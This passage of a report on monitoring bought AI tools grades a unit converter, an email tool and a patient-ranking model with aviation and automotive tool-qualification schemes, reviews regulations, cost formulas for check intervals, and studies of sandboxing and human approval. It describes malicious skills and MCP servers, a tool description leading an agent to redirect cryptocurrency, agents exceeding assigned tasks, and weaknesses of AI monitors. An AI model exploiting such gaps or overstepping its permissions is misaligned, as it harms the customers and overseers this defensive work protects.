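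Probes and classifiers now cost little to run, but monitoring is still limited by the time people have to read alerts. If each of the 30 tools handled a million calls a year and raised false alarms at the rate in the earlier example, reviewing all the false alarms would take 2,500 hours, more than most people work in a year. The low cost of computing is a good reason to give every tool the automatic checks that rarely need a person, such as comparing the hash of a pinned package, but it does not give people enough time for close reading of all 30.

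A harder objection is that customers can misjudge what a tool does and what it has the authority to do. An attacker who knows that customers barely monitor calculators has a reason to disguise malicious software as one, and the attack then arrives where monitoring is weakest.

Equal monitoring would not close that gap, since 20 minutes a week is too little to find a well-hidden attack in any tool. It is better to judge a tool's authority by what the machine allows it to do, not by its description. A calculator that cannot open files or network connections is hard to use for theft, whatever its author intended. Mistakes about a tool's function are harder to prevent because staff find new uses for it after approval. A customer should therefore also spend a little time monitoring randomly chosen tools from the group it considers harmless.

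Later checks can become less reliable too. People who have seen a thousand right answers may stop checking the next one, and a tool that was safe only because somebody checked its output then becomes dangerous, even though the tool hasn't changed. Customers should therefore rely on a check only after testing it. For example, an engineering firm could plant 20 wrong conversions in practice drawings and count how many its reviewers find. Even finding all 20 would be consistent with missing up to 14% of such errors.

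The check also has to come before the harm, and a clinician who eventually reads every message may reach an emergency too late.

### How car and aircraft engineers grade their tools

Car and aircraft engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in compilers, test programs and other software tools, where a fault can introduce an error into the product or hide one that is already there. Their safety standards grade a tool by the job it does.

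ISO 26262 is the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe how engineers apply it. They list every use of every tool and ask two questions about each use:

- Could a failure of the tool put a safety-related fault into the product?
- Could a failure of the tool cause someone to overlook such a fault?

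If both answers are no, the use has tool impact TI1. Otherwise it has impact TI2, and the engineers list the ways the tool could fail and look for steps in their process that would prevent or detect each failure. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines three levels of tool error detection: TD1 for high confidence that those steps would work, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for all other cases. Impact and detection together determine the tool confidence level (TCL), as Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* sets out:

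| Tool impact | Tool error detection | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Needed |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Needed |

The name is confusing because TCL3 marks the tools that need the most evidence, not the most trusted ones. Qualification means gathering that evidence, for example through extensive tests. itemis' *Tool Qualification* adds that the recommended methods depend on the safety level of the vehicle function under development, so the severity of a failure matters as well as the chance of catching it.

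Most tools have impact TI2, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, so a tool's class depends mainly on its detection level. A single failure that nobody would catch is enough to put a tool in the strictest class, TCL3. Reactive Systems studied its own product, Reactis, and found at least one error at level TD3 in most of the product's uses, so it generally rates Reactis TCL3.

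Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a team that packs its finished files with Zip. Zip could corrupt a file, so it has impact TI2. The team then unpacks the archive and uses a second program, Diff, to compare the result with the originals. If the team has high confidence in that comparison, Zip needs no qualification. Diff also has an impact, because it could fail to reveal a corrupted file.

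Aviation uses a finer scale. DO-178C is the main guidance on airborne software, and DO-330 is a companion document on tools. Under these, a tool needs qualification when it automates required work and nobody verifies its output, as Rapita Systems explains. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. It depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the aircraft software, from A for the most dangerous failures to D:

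| What the tool could do wrong | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion 1: insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when developers have also dropped other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

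A tool that can insert an error gets a stricter grade than one that can only miss an error. This makes sense because an inserted error goes straight into the software, while missing an error does harm only if somebody has already made one.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains why dropping other checks raises the grade. Aviation relies on several overlapping checks, so a tool that replaces one of them leaves fewer chances to catch an error. Suppose an analyser proves that a program never divides by zero. The analyser falls under criterion 3 if the developers use it only for that, but under criterion 2 if they also cancel some of their tests because of the proof.

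Pothon also says that developers who lack the evidence for TQL-4 may still use the tool at TQL-5, but can count its result only towards the check it performs directly. A clinic could treat a rented model the same way. If the supplier cannot show how well the model ranks messages, the clinic can keep using it but should not cancel the nurse's hourly look through the inbox.

### Grading the converter, the email tool and the ranking model

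Both schemes can cover AI tools if "a safety-related fault in the product" becomes "serious harm to the customer or to others". The grades then depend heavily on the use:

| Tool and use | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Converter, distances in a travel note | TI1, so TCL1 | No qualification |
| Converter, drawing that a second program recalculates | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 | No qualification |
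| Converter, drawing that nobody checks | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | Criterion 1 |
| Email tool, sending messages | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | Criterion 1 |
| Ranking model, ordering patients' messages | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | Criterion 1 or 2 |

The converter gets both the lowest and the highest grade, although its code is the same in each case. The mail provider's record would show an extra recipient, but only after the message has been sent, so the email tool still gets TD3. A car maker has more time, because a test a week later can still catch a fault before the car is on the road.

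The aviation scheme can classify the ranking model in more than one way. If the product is the order of the inbox, a bad ranking inserts an error into it, which is criterion 1. If the model is a filter that helps clinicians find emergencies, it can only miss one, which is criterion 2 if the clinic has stopped scanning new messages by hand and criterion 3 if it has not. For the most dangerous failures, the first reading puts the tool at TQL-1 and the second at TQL-4 or TQL-5. ISO 26262 avoids the problem because it counts both adding a fault and hiding one as TI2. That suits tools that sort or filter, since a clinic may have no other check to catch an emergency the tool misses.

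The analogy fails when the tool changes. Car and aircraft engineers qualify a fixed version of a tool. When developers want to modify it, the US aviation regulator's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (FAA, 2017) directs them to determine its qualification requirements again. This works because the developers know about the change. The clinic's provider can replace the ranking model overnight without telling the clinic, and tests of the old version then show little about the new one.

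The model remains TCL3 as long as the clinic uses it in the same way, because any version can still place an emergency too low on the list. The qualification evidence does not stay valid for as long. A customer can therefore use the grading from these standards, but has to keep renewing the evidence instead of qualifying the tool once.

The schemes also do not consider a tool's authority. The two questions in ISO 26262 concern faults in a product, and Wildmoser and colleagues define a tool failure as an unexpected output or result. A program that returned the right answer while copying the user's files would not count as having failed under that definition.

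### When the advertised function misleads

The malicious calculator skill that Liu and colleagues found did arithmetic and also gave an attacker control of the user's machine. Sorting tools by function would put it in the least-watched group with the unit converter, but its authority puts it among the most dangerous tools, because it can do anything the user's account can do. The sandbox studies showed that harmless skills also often have far more authority than their jobs need.

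The customer can run the calculator without access to files or the network, which makes its low grade accurate. Closer monitoring is a poor substitute. If the customer cannot restrict access, it should grade the calculator as a program with full access to the machine.

A program that summarises patients' records has little authority, since it only reads and returns text, and its advertised function sounds harmless, but its mistakes can harm patients. If a doctor relies on its one-page summary of a 40-page record to choose an antibiotic, the summary might leave out an allergic reaction to penicillin. The doctor might notice a false statement that looked odd, but cannot notice an omission without opening the record, so the detection level for omissions is TD3.

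Memorandum M-25-21 from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets stricter rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health, safety or employment.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the hiring decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy &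 Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that summaries and recommendations can strongly influence who gets the job, even when a person makes the final decision.

OPM's condition is reasonable when officials meet it, but a summary saves time mainly by sparing people the full text. The more time it saves, the less likely it is that anyone has reviewed the data independently. OMB's memorandum warns that risk can arise even if the AI "merely informs" a decision and a person oversees it. A customer can check whether its own staff meet the condition by measuring how often they open the original document before they decide.

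The summariser's function can also change without an update. A clinic may approve it for meeting notes, and a month later a doctor may start using it on patients' records. Some rules already depend on how AI is used. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that an AI output's status as a federal record depends partly on whether the agency relies on it in making decisions.

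A customer may use an AI model to monitor its other tools. The model is advertised as making things safer, but it can do harm by missing something. If the customer has cancelled other checks because of it, it resembles a criterion 2 tool in the aviation scheme. Like any monitor, it may also have more authority than the tools it watches.

A simple program can check the monitor, so in practice the chain of monitors watching monitors can be short. Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor recognises 80% of harmful calls, so one call in 50,000 does harm unnoticed. If the monitor stops working, that rate rises fivefold without triggering an alert. To detect such a failure, the program can send the monitor one planted harmful call a day and check whether it reacts. A working monitor would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time, so three misses in a row are good evidence of a fault.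 The planted calls have to resemble real harmful ones, and the test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch attacks that the customer has not imagined.

A monitor built on the same AI model as the tool it watches deserves extra suspicion, because the two may share blind spots. Planted calls can reveal these shared blind spots only if some of the calls are based on mistakes the tool has made.

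#### Assessing authority separately

The maker's description of a tool is a poor guide to how closely to monitor it, because the customer's staff determine its real function and the installation determines its authority. The customer therefore has to assess the two separately. To assess function, it asks who acts on the output, what they would do if the output were wrong, and whether they would notice in time. To assess authority, it lists the accounts, files, network connections and passwords the tool can use, and the other tools in the same session.

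| Tool | Real function | Authority | What should set the depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator skill | Arithmetic | Everything the user's account can do | Authority |
| Summariser | Basis for a treatment | Reads patients' records | Function |
| AI monitor | Reason to drop other checks | Reads all traffic, may block calls | Both |
| Email tool | Correspondence in the owner's name | Reads and sends all mail | Mainly authority |

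The customer should use the higher of the two grades rather than the average, because a harmless function does not limit a theft. A later check on the output lowers only the grade for function. If a nurse compares every summary with the full record, the summariser can no longer mislead the doctor, but it could still leak the record.

### What the rules require

Several governments have written proportion into their rules, though they place the duty on different people.

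| Rule | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Makers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Monitor operation, suspend use if a risk appears, keep logs | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
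| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Monitor high-impact uses for changes and harmful effects | Deadline passed on 3 April 2026 |
| Australia's government AI standard | Government agencies | Test periodically and monitor against set criteria | Worded as a requirement |

In the European Commission's current text, *Article 72* of the EU's AI Act requires a system's maker, which the Act calls its provider, to set up monitoring "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks" of the system. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, so providers do not yet know what it will accept as proportionate.

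The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep any of the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

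These duties may give the clinic less than it needs. The provider writes the instructions, so if they lack detail, the monitoring will be limited too. The logs of a hosted model may also be on the provider's servers, outside the clinic's control.

Six months can also be too short. In the earlier example of a customer who examined 1% of calls, the first detection took 125 days on average. Detection would take longer than six months nearly a quarter of the time, and by then a customer who kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the record of when the harm began.

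The dates have changed. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and credit assessment. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 26. Article 72 is in another chapter, but the requirements that providers must monitor against start on the same dates.

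If the ranking model counts as a medical device, its maker can learn what is expected from guidance under existing EU device rules, without waiting for the AI Act. That guidance, issued in December 2025 and summarised in IPN's *MDCG 2025-10*, describes surveillance suited to the device's risk and type. RAPS's *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations* reports that manufacturers must specify in their plan what they monitor, how often and by which methods.

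**The United States.** M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, reminds agencies that risk management should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". For high-impact AI, agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in how they use it or in its data. They had a year to document this monitoring and their other safeguards, or stop using the AI. Patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment are presumed to be high-impact uses, so a federal clinic whose staff followed the ranking model's order would probably have to comply.

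Compliance has been uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses. NASA was still developing monitoring protocols for its only high-impact use. The Environmental Protection Agency removed a records system from the high-impact category, and the Department of Energy removed two general-purpose assistants, which exempted all three from the requirements.

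Those decisions may have been right, but they show a weakness in any graded scheme. The people who choose the grade often have to do the work that a high grade brings, so they have a reason to choose a low one. General-purpose assistants are especially hard to grade, because one employee uses them to tidy a memo and another to assess a claim. A customer can reduce both problems by having someone outside the team approve each low grade, and by grading uses instead of products.

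Waivers can also weaken the rules. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement of M-25-21 only after a written risk assessment, and must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The Department of Homeland Security's own AI directive took effect in September 2026. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements if the waiver is consistent with government-wide policy, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Critics quoted in the article doubt that this condition will restrain anyone, because the directive provides for no independent review and no expiry date.

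*Statement 38* of the Australian government's AI technical standard lists twelve monitoring criteria that agencies must meet. They cover errors, safety, security, drift, cost and how well people work with the system, among other things. The statement suggests tracing how people use the system's outputs, which would let a clinic discover that people had started using a meeting-notes summariser on patients' records. The statement does not itself vary the criteria by risk.

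Guidance for British police forces is closer to a graded scheme. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* recommends thresholds that trigger human review and retesting, and regular tests even when no threshold has been crossed. The frequency and extent of those tests should match the tool's risks. The guidance also advises forces that license a tool to watch for the supplier's upgrades.

### A ladder of five steps

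None of these rules specifies which monitoring method suits which tool. The ladder below combines the grading used in safety engineering with the methods described in earlier sections. It is not an established standard.

| Step | What the customer does | When it is enough | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Pin only | Fixes the version and leaves it alone | The code is short and readable, the tool has almost no authority, and mistakes are obvious or harmless | Anything the approval missed |
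| 2. Alert on change | Compares hashes or version identifiers and examines what changed | Harm would most likely arrive with an update that the customer can see | Faults present from the start, and changes on the maker's server |
| 3. Scheduled probes | Repeats test questions and compares the answers | The maker can change the tool unseen, and the answers matter | Side effects and rare faults |
| 4. Sampled review of real use | Examines a random share of real calls and their results | Errors build up slowly, or people can put them right | A single serious act outside the sample |
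| 5. Every call examined before it takes effect | Lets a rule, a detector or a person stop a call | One call could do serious harm that nobody can reverse | Harm invisible at the point where the call is stopped |

The customer places a tool by considering the worst one call could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a tested check would catch it first. The customer calculates separately whether a step is worth its price.

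The unit converter belongs on step 1 if it runs offline with a pinned version. If it fetches its conversion factors from the maker's server, its answers can change even though the version is pinned, so a few daily probes with known results would be sensible. When its results go into a drawing that nobody checks, the firm can recalculate every conversion with a second program before using the result, which is step 5 and costs almost nothing for arithmetic.

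The email tool needs different steps for different actions. Searching the mailbox can stay on step 4, but sending a contract to a new address belongs on step 5 because nobody can reliably recall the email once it is sent. In the earlier example, if only messages to addresses the office had never used were held, a person would review nine of the ten harmful calls, and 99% of all calls would go through without being held.

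Approval at a gateway cannot stop a remote server from copying the mail afterwards. The office also has to review the mail provider's record of sent messages (step 4) and keep step 2 to learn when a definition changes. A higher step therefore does not always replace the ones below it.

The clinic cannot use step 1 for its ranking model because the provider does not offer a fixed version. It can use step 2 if each response carries a version identifier. It mainly needs step 3, using its clear-cut pairs of messages, and step 4, using its random sample of low-ranked ones. Full use of step 5 would require a clinician to read every message before the order took effect, which would make the model pointless. A narrower version is still worthwhile, such as a simple rule that could send any message mentioning chest pain straight to a nurse, whatever rank the model gives it.

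The clinic will find it harder to decide how many messages the clinician should read. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question in the field, so the clinic has to choose a number it can afford and adjust that number as it finds mistakes.

A tool should be monitored more deeply when its use or authority grows, even if its code has not changed. M-25-21 usefully counts a new context, scope or purpose as a "significant modification" if the change makes earlier evaluations misleading. Reducing the monitoring requires more care, because a record without problems counts only from the last change in the tool or its use.

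## When monitoring is worth its cost, and what can replace it

A customer should add a monitoring step when it expects the step to prevent more loss than the step costs. It should also compare the step with the best alternative, because many monitors look worthwhile when compared only with doing nothing. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

| Option | Cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
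| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Monitor the tool | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Remove a permission the tool does not need | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Do both | $2,500 | $400 | $2,900 |

Monitoring saves $4,000 compared with doing nothing, so a customer who considered only those two options would pay for it. Removing the permission costs less and prevents more loss. Once the permission is gone, the monitor would cost $2,000 and prevent at most another $600 of loss.

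### The value of an alarm depends on the response

In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) studied monitors that restart an AI agent when it seems to be failing. They calculated that a monitor with 90% accuracy could lower the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the new attempt succeeds.

This range results, for example, if half of all attempts fail and the monitor judges 90% of both good and bad attempts correctly. If restarts never work, the monitor only lowers the success rate, by 5 percentage points, because it stops a tenth of the good attempts. If 80% of restarts work, the monitor adds 36 points by rescuing failing attempts and loses 1 point by stopping good ones. Similarly, even a perfectly accurate alarm about the clinic's ranking model prevents nothing if the clinic has no staff to read messages in order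 of arrival instead.

False alarms can also cancel the benefit of monitoring. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that stop and reset a simulated robot arm. Under its cost assumptions, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worthwhile only if it interrupted no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 assessments, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed a monitor doing better than never intervening.

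In simplified form, the highest false alarm rate that a customer can afford is

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × (s / k),

where p is the share of calls that are harmful, s is the average saving per harmful call and k is the cost of stopping a harmless one. Take an email gateway where one call in 10,000 is harmful, blocking it saves $500, and a wrongly blocked call wastes ten minutes of an employee's time, or about $9. A detector that catches every harmful call can then wrongly block up to about 0.56% of harmless ones before it does more damage than good.

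The monitor's running costs also matter. *StopLoss* (2026) compared ways of stopping coding agents that were going to fail. In one test, a judge based on Claude Opus 5 was best at ranking runs by risk of failure, but it raised the cost per solved task by a third because it cost more to run than it saved.

### How often to check for harm that builds up

Some harm is cumulative and grows until somebody notices. If an update makes the ranking model slightly worse, more patients are delayed each day the problem continues. Other harm is immediate because a single call does most of the damage, as when an agent emails a confidential contract to the wrong company.

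For cumulative harm, the customer can calculate how often to check. The simplest version makes four assumptions:

1. Harmful changes arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per day, and are rare compared with checks.
2. After a change, the customer loses ℓ per day until a check finds it.
3. Each check costs c, takes no time and always recognises a harmful change.
4. The customer can stop the loss as soon as it knows.

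Checking every T days costs c/T per day. A change falls, on average, halfway between two checks, so the loss continues for T/2 days. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* uses the same step for machines whose faults only an inspection can reveal. The expected loss is therefore λℓT/2 per day, and the total daily cost is

K(T) = c/T + λℓT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its slope, −c/T² + λℓ/2, equals zero, which gives

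T = √(2c / (λℓ)).

At this interval, the customer spends as much on checks as it loses to changes it has not yet found. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes a more general rule that reduces to this formula when the failure rate is constant. In the paper's numerical example, where the failure rate rises over time, the rule costs about 0.5% more than the exact best schedule.

Suppose that a check costs $5 and that the hosted model undergoes one harmful change a year, so λ is 1/365. The loss depends on what the customer uses the model for:

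| Use of the same model | Loss per day | Best interval | Checks per year | Remaining loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking patients' messages | $1,000 | 1.9 days | $955 | $955 |
| Sorting newsletters | $1 | 60 days | $30 | $30 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how often bought AI tools change for the worse. Of the registry entries that Bharti followed, 11.9% changed within 30 days. If a tool changed that often and one change in 100 did harm, a harmful change would come about once in 69 years, and the best interval at $1,000 a day would be 16 days.

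A rough estimate of the daily loss is often good enough. A customer who underestimates it by a factor of four will check half as often as it should, but its total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also derives a schedule that limits the worst outcome when the probability of failure is unknown.

Real checks sometimes miss a change, and Kaio and Osaki cover this case as well. If each check recognises a harmful change with probability d, the interval becomes

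T = √(2cd / ((2 − d)λℓ)).

A check that misses half of all harmful changes should therefore run every 1.1 days instead of every 1.9. This works only if each check has an independent chance of finding the problem, so the customer has to vary its probe questions.

False alarms add to the cost of checking, so the best interval between checks is longer. If one check in 20 raises a false alarm that costs $100 to investigate, the average cost of a check doubles to $10 and the best interval rises to 2.7 days.

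The formula also assumes that nobody would notice the harm without a check. If the newsletter's readers complained within 20 days of a fault, the fault would cost at most $20 a year. Checking every 60 days would cost $30 a year, so the customer should rely on the complaints.

### Why immediate harm needs prevention

A monitor that checks records afterwards cannot undo the first harmful act. If n such acts would otherwise occur, each causing a loss of L, the monitor can prevent a loss of at most (n − 1)L. It therefore cannot prevent the loss from a contract sent once, but it could prevent up to 99.9% of the loss from an update that would copy 1,000 emails of equal value.

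Many attacks do both kinds of harm. The copying in the postmark-mcp case continued with every message, so early detection would have helped, but one stolen message containing a password could have done serious damage. Prevention therefore has to come first when a single call can do serious and lasting harm. Rostamzadeh and colleagues base their primary defences on the same principle.

### Removing access and credentials

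The simplest prevention is to remove any access the tool does not need. A converter without network access cannot send files to anyone, and an email tool with a read-only credential cannot send messages. These limits hold even if the customer does not recognise an attack.

Customers usually have to set these limits themselves. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that local MCP servers run without isolation unless the client supplies it. Anthropic's coding agent can isolate skills from files and the network, but the user has to turn this on.

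A remote server has no direct access to the user's machine, but it can use any credential the customer gives it. If a credential lets it read a mailbox, it can copy the mail to its maker's computers. Only a narrower credential, such as one limited to a single folder, reduces that risk.

#### AgentBound

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, describe a system for enforcing such limits outside the tool. It borrows its approach from Android phones, where an app has to declare the permissions it needs:

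1. A file called a manifest lists the general abilities that an MCP server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet.
2. The user approves specific permissions, for example one folder and one web address.
3. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges and blocks anything the user has not approved.

Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers, then asked the developers of 96 of them whether the manifests were correct. They report that 80.9% were, but that figure appears to come from only 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, because about three-quarters of the developers did not reply and a few cases were still under discussion.

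They also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic versions matched 96.5% of the entries, but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the differences were missing permissions, which would tend to break a legitimate tool rather than expose the user. Someone therefore has to review a manifest before relying on it.

In security tests, the container stopped a server from stealing a private key and blocked two others that tried to contact an unapproved address. It did not stop a tool description that led the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, or an attack through a database that the server was allowed to use. Both attacks stayed within the approved permissions. On another set of ten deliberately vulnerable servers, it countered the attacks on six, failed on three and had mixed results on the last.

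The protection takes little computing time. It added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup and, on average, no more than 0.6 milliseconds to each operation.

AgentBound would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp from copying emails, because the tool sent the copies through the same mail service as legitimate messages. AgentBound also cannot confine a remote server, which runs on somebody else's computer. Access restrictions like AgentBound's are most useful when harmful behaviour requires access that the tool's normal work does not.

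#### Limits on amounts

Customers can also limit how much a tool may do. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps running totals and checks them before each call. For an email tool, the customer could set a fixed cap of 20 new recipients a day. The cap limits repetition but does not prevent the first bad message. If it cuts the possible daily loss by three-quarters, the customer needs to check only half as often.

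The cap has to be firm. *RATION* also has softer thresholds, which trigger a hold on the call and a prompt for the agent to reconsider. Each threshold rises by half after every intervention, so after five it is more than seven times its original level. The increases avoid constant interruptions, but they leave little protection against an agent that keeps trying.

### Asking people to approve actions

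People can stop an unusual action that no fixed rule covers, but they often approve harmful requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

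Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Other studies found better results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Those who first wrote standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about.

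How well reviewers catch unsafe actions also depends on what the approval request shows them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies detailed invoices into a file, then asks to email it. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object. Participants approved 55% of unsafe actions when they saw an ordinary request, and 24.2% when the screen also explained what the earlier steps and the pending action would do together.

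Most of that improvement came from showing more information. A plain list of earlier events alone reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further reduction with the fuller explanation could be due to chance. The fuller explanation also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

| Study and type of request | Requests to refuse in each session | Share refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, single command | 1 | 13.6% |
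| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, plain description of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The tasks differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the lowest rate comes from the only study in which bad requests were rare, as they usually are in real work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that 80 of the 290 reports it examined involved users who had turned on automatic approval. A customer should therefore require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm, and show the person approving them their full effect.

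An automated monitor that blocks actions can prevent immediate harm, unlike one that reads logs afterwards. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Checking the output independently

For some tools, checking every answer is cheaper than monitoring the tool's behaviour. Recalculating every conversion in an engineering drawing, for example, catches wrong results whatever their cause.

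The check must not share the tool's blind spots. Simple rules avoid some of these blind spots, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that they offer limited coverage of new kinds of failure. Output checks also miss any theft that leaves the answer unchanged.

### Sharing the work of monitoring

A registry can examine tools on behalf of all its users. According to OpenClaw, the project behind the ClawHub marketplace, the malware service VirusTotal now scans ClawHub's skills. ClawHub blocks any skill that VirusTotal classifies as malicious and rescans all active skills daily. Unit 42, a security research team, reports that ClawHub introduced the scans after earlier attacks, including one in which one publisher put the same malicious code into most of its skills.

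Daily rescans require no work from the customer, but they do not observe the skills in use. OpenClaw's maintainers called the scans "not a silver bullet" and said well-hidden instructions could get past them, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

Reviewing changed descriptions can be manageable for a registry. Bharti counted about 39 a day in the official MCP registry, which had nearly 19,000 servers. At five minutes each, the reviews would take a little over three hours a day. The registry would still have to examine code and live behaviour separately.

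Shared probes could help customers of hosted models. If 200 clinics split the cost of each $5 check, each would pay 2.5 cents, and the best interval between checks at a loss of $1,000 a day would fall from 1.9 days to about three hours. The clinics could also publish the results for others to use.

A public tracker would also have limits. The provider might serve the tracker and the clinics different versions of the model, or recognise the tracker's queries and handle them more carefully. Each clinic would still need to review some of its own messages.

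### Monitoring by default or restricting first

The case for monitoring every tool by default is that customers can restrict only the risks they have thought of, and some harmful acts use the same permissions that a tool needs for its work. Staff also find new uses for tools after approval. If data leaks, a log may be the only way to find out whose data it was and when it leaked, and nobody can create one afterwards. Storing basic records is often cheap compared with investigating an incident without them.

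A restriction on what a tool can do stops the first harmful call, even if nobody would have recognised the attack. Unlike monitoring, it produces no alerts for people to read and no extra copy of private data. Restrictions also make monitoring easier. If a tool may contact only one address, any attempt to reach another is suspicious, whereas the same connection could be normal for an unrestricted tool.

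When a tool can do its job without a certain kind of access, customers should usually remove that access before turning to monitoring. They should keep at least a basic record of the calls the tool can still make, because recording costs much less than having people review everything. They should reserve human review for harmful actions that the tool can still take. To protect patients' privacy, the clinic can record message numbers, model versions and rankings, and store the full text only for the messages it reviews.

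### Decisions for the three tools

The customer should pin the unit converter's version and run it without access to files or the network. These measures leave almost nothing for a monitor to find, so the customer should not monitor it.

That decision would change if the converter fetched its conversion factors from the maker's server. If a harmful change happened once a year and caused a loss of $10 a day, and each automated probe cost one cent, the best interval between probes would be about 20 hours, so a daily probe would be sensible.

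The office should limit the email tool to the folders it needs, cap the number of messages it sends, and hold any addressed to new recipients for approval. Software should also compare the mail provider's record with the agent's requests.

The approvals can be worth their cost, as an example with invented figures shows. An office sends 2,000 emails a month through the tool, 20 of them to new addresses. Reviewing those 20 at one minute each costs about $212 a year at $53 an hour, the hourly cost in the heart clinics. If misdirected emails to new addresses would otherwise cost $10,000 a year on average, reviewers who caught only 13.6% of them would still save $1,360 a year.

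At that low rate, the approvals are not worth their cost if the expected loss is below about $1,560 a year. An office that sends only routine announcements could drop the approvals and keep the cap and the automatic comparison.

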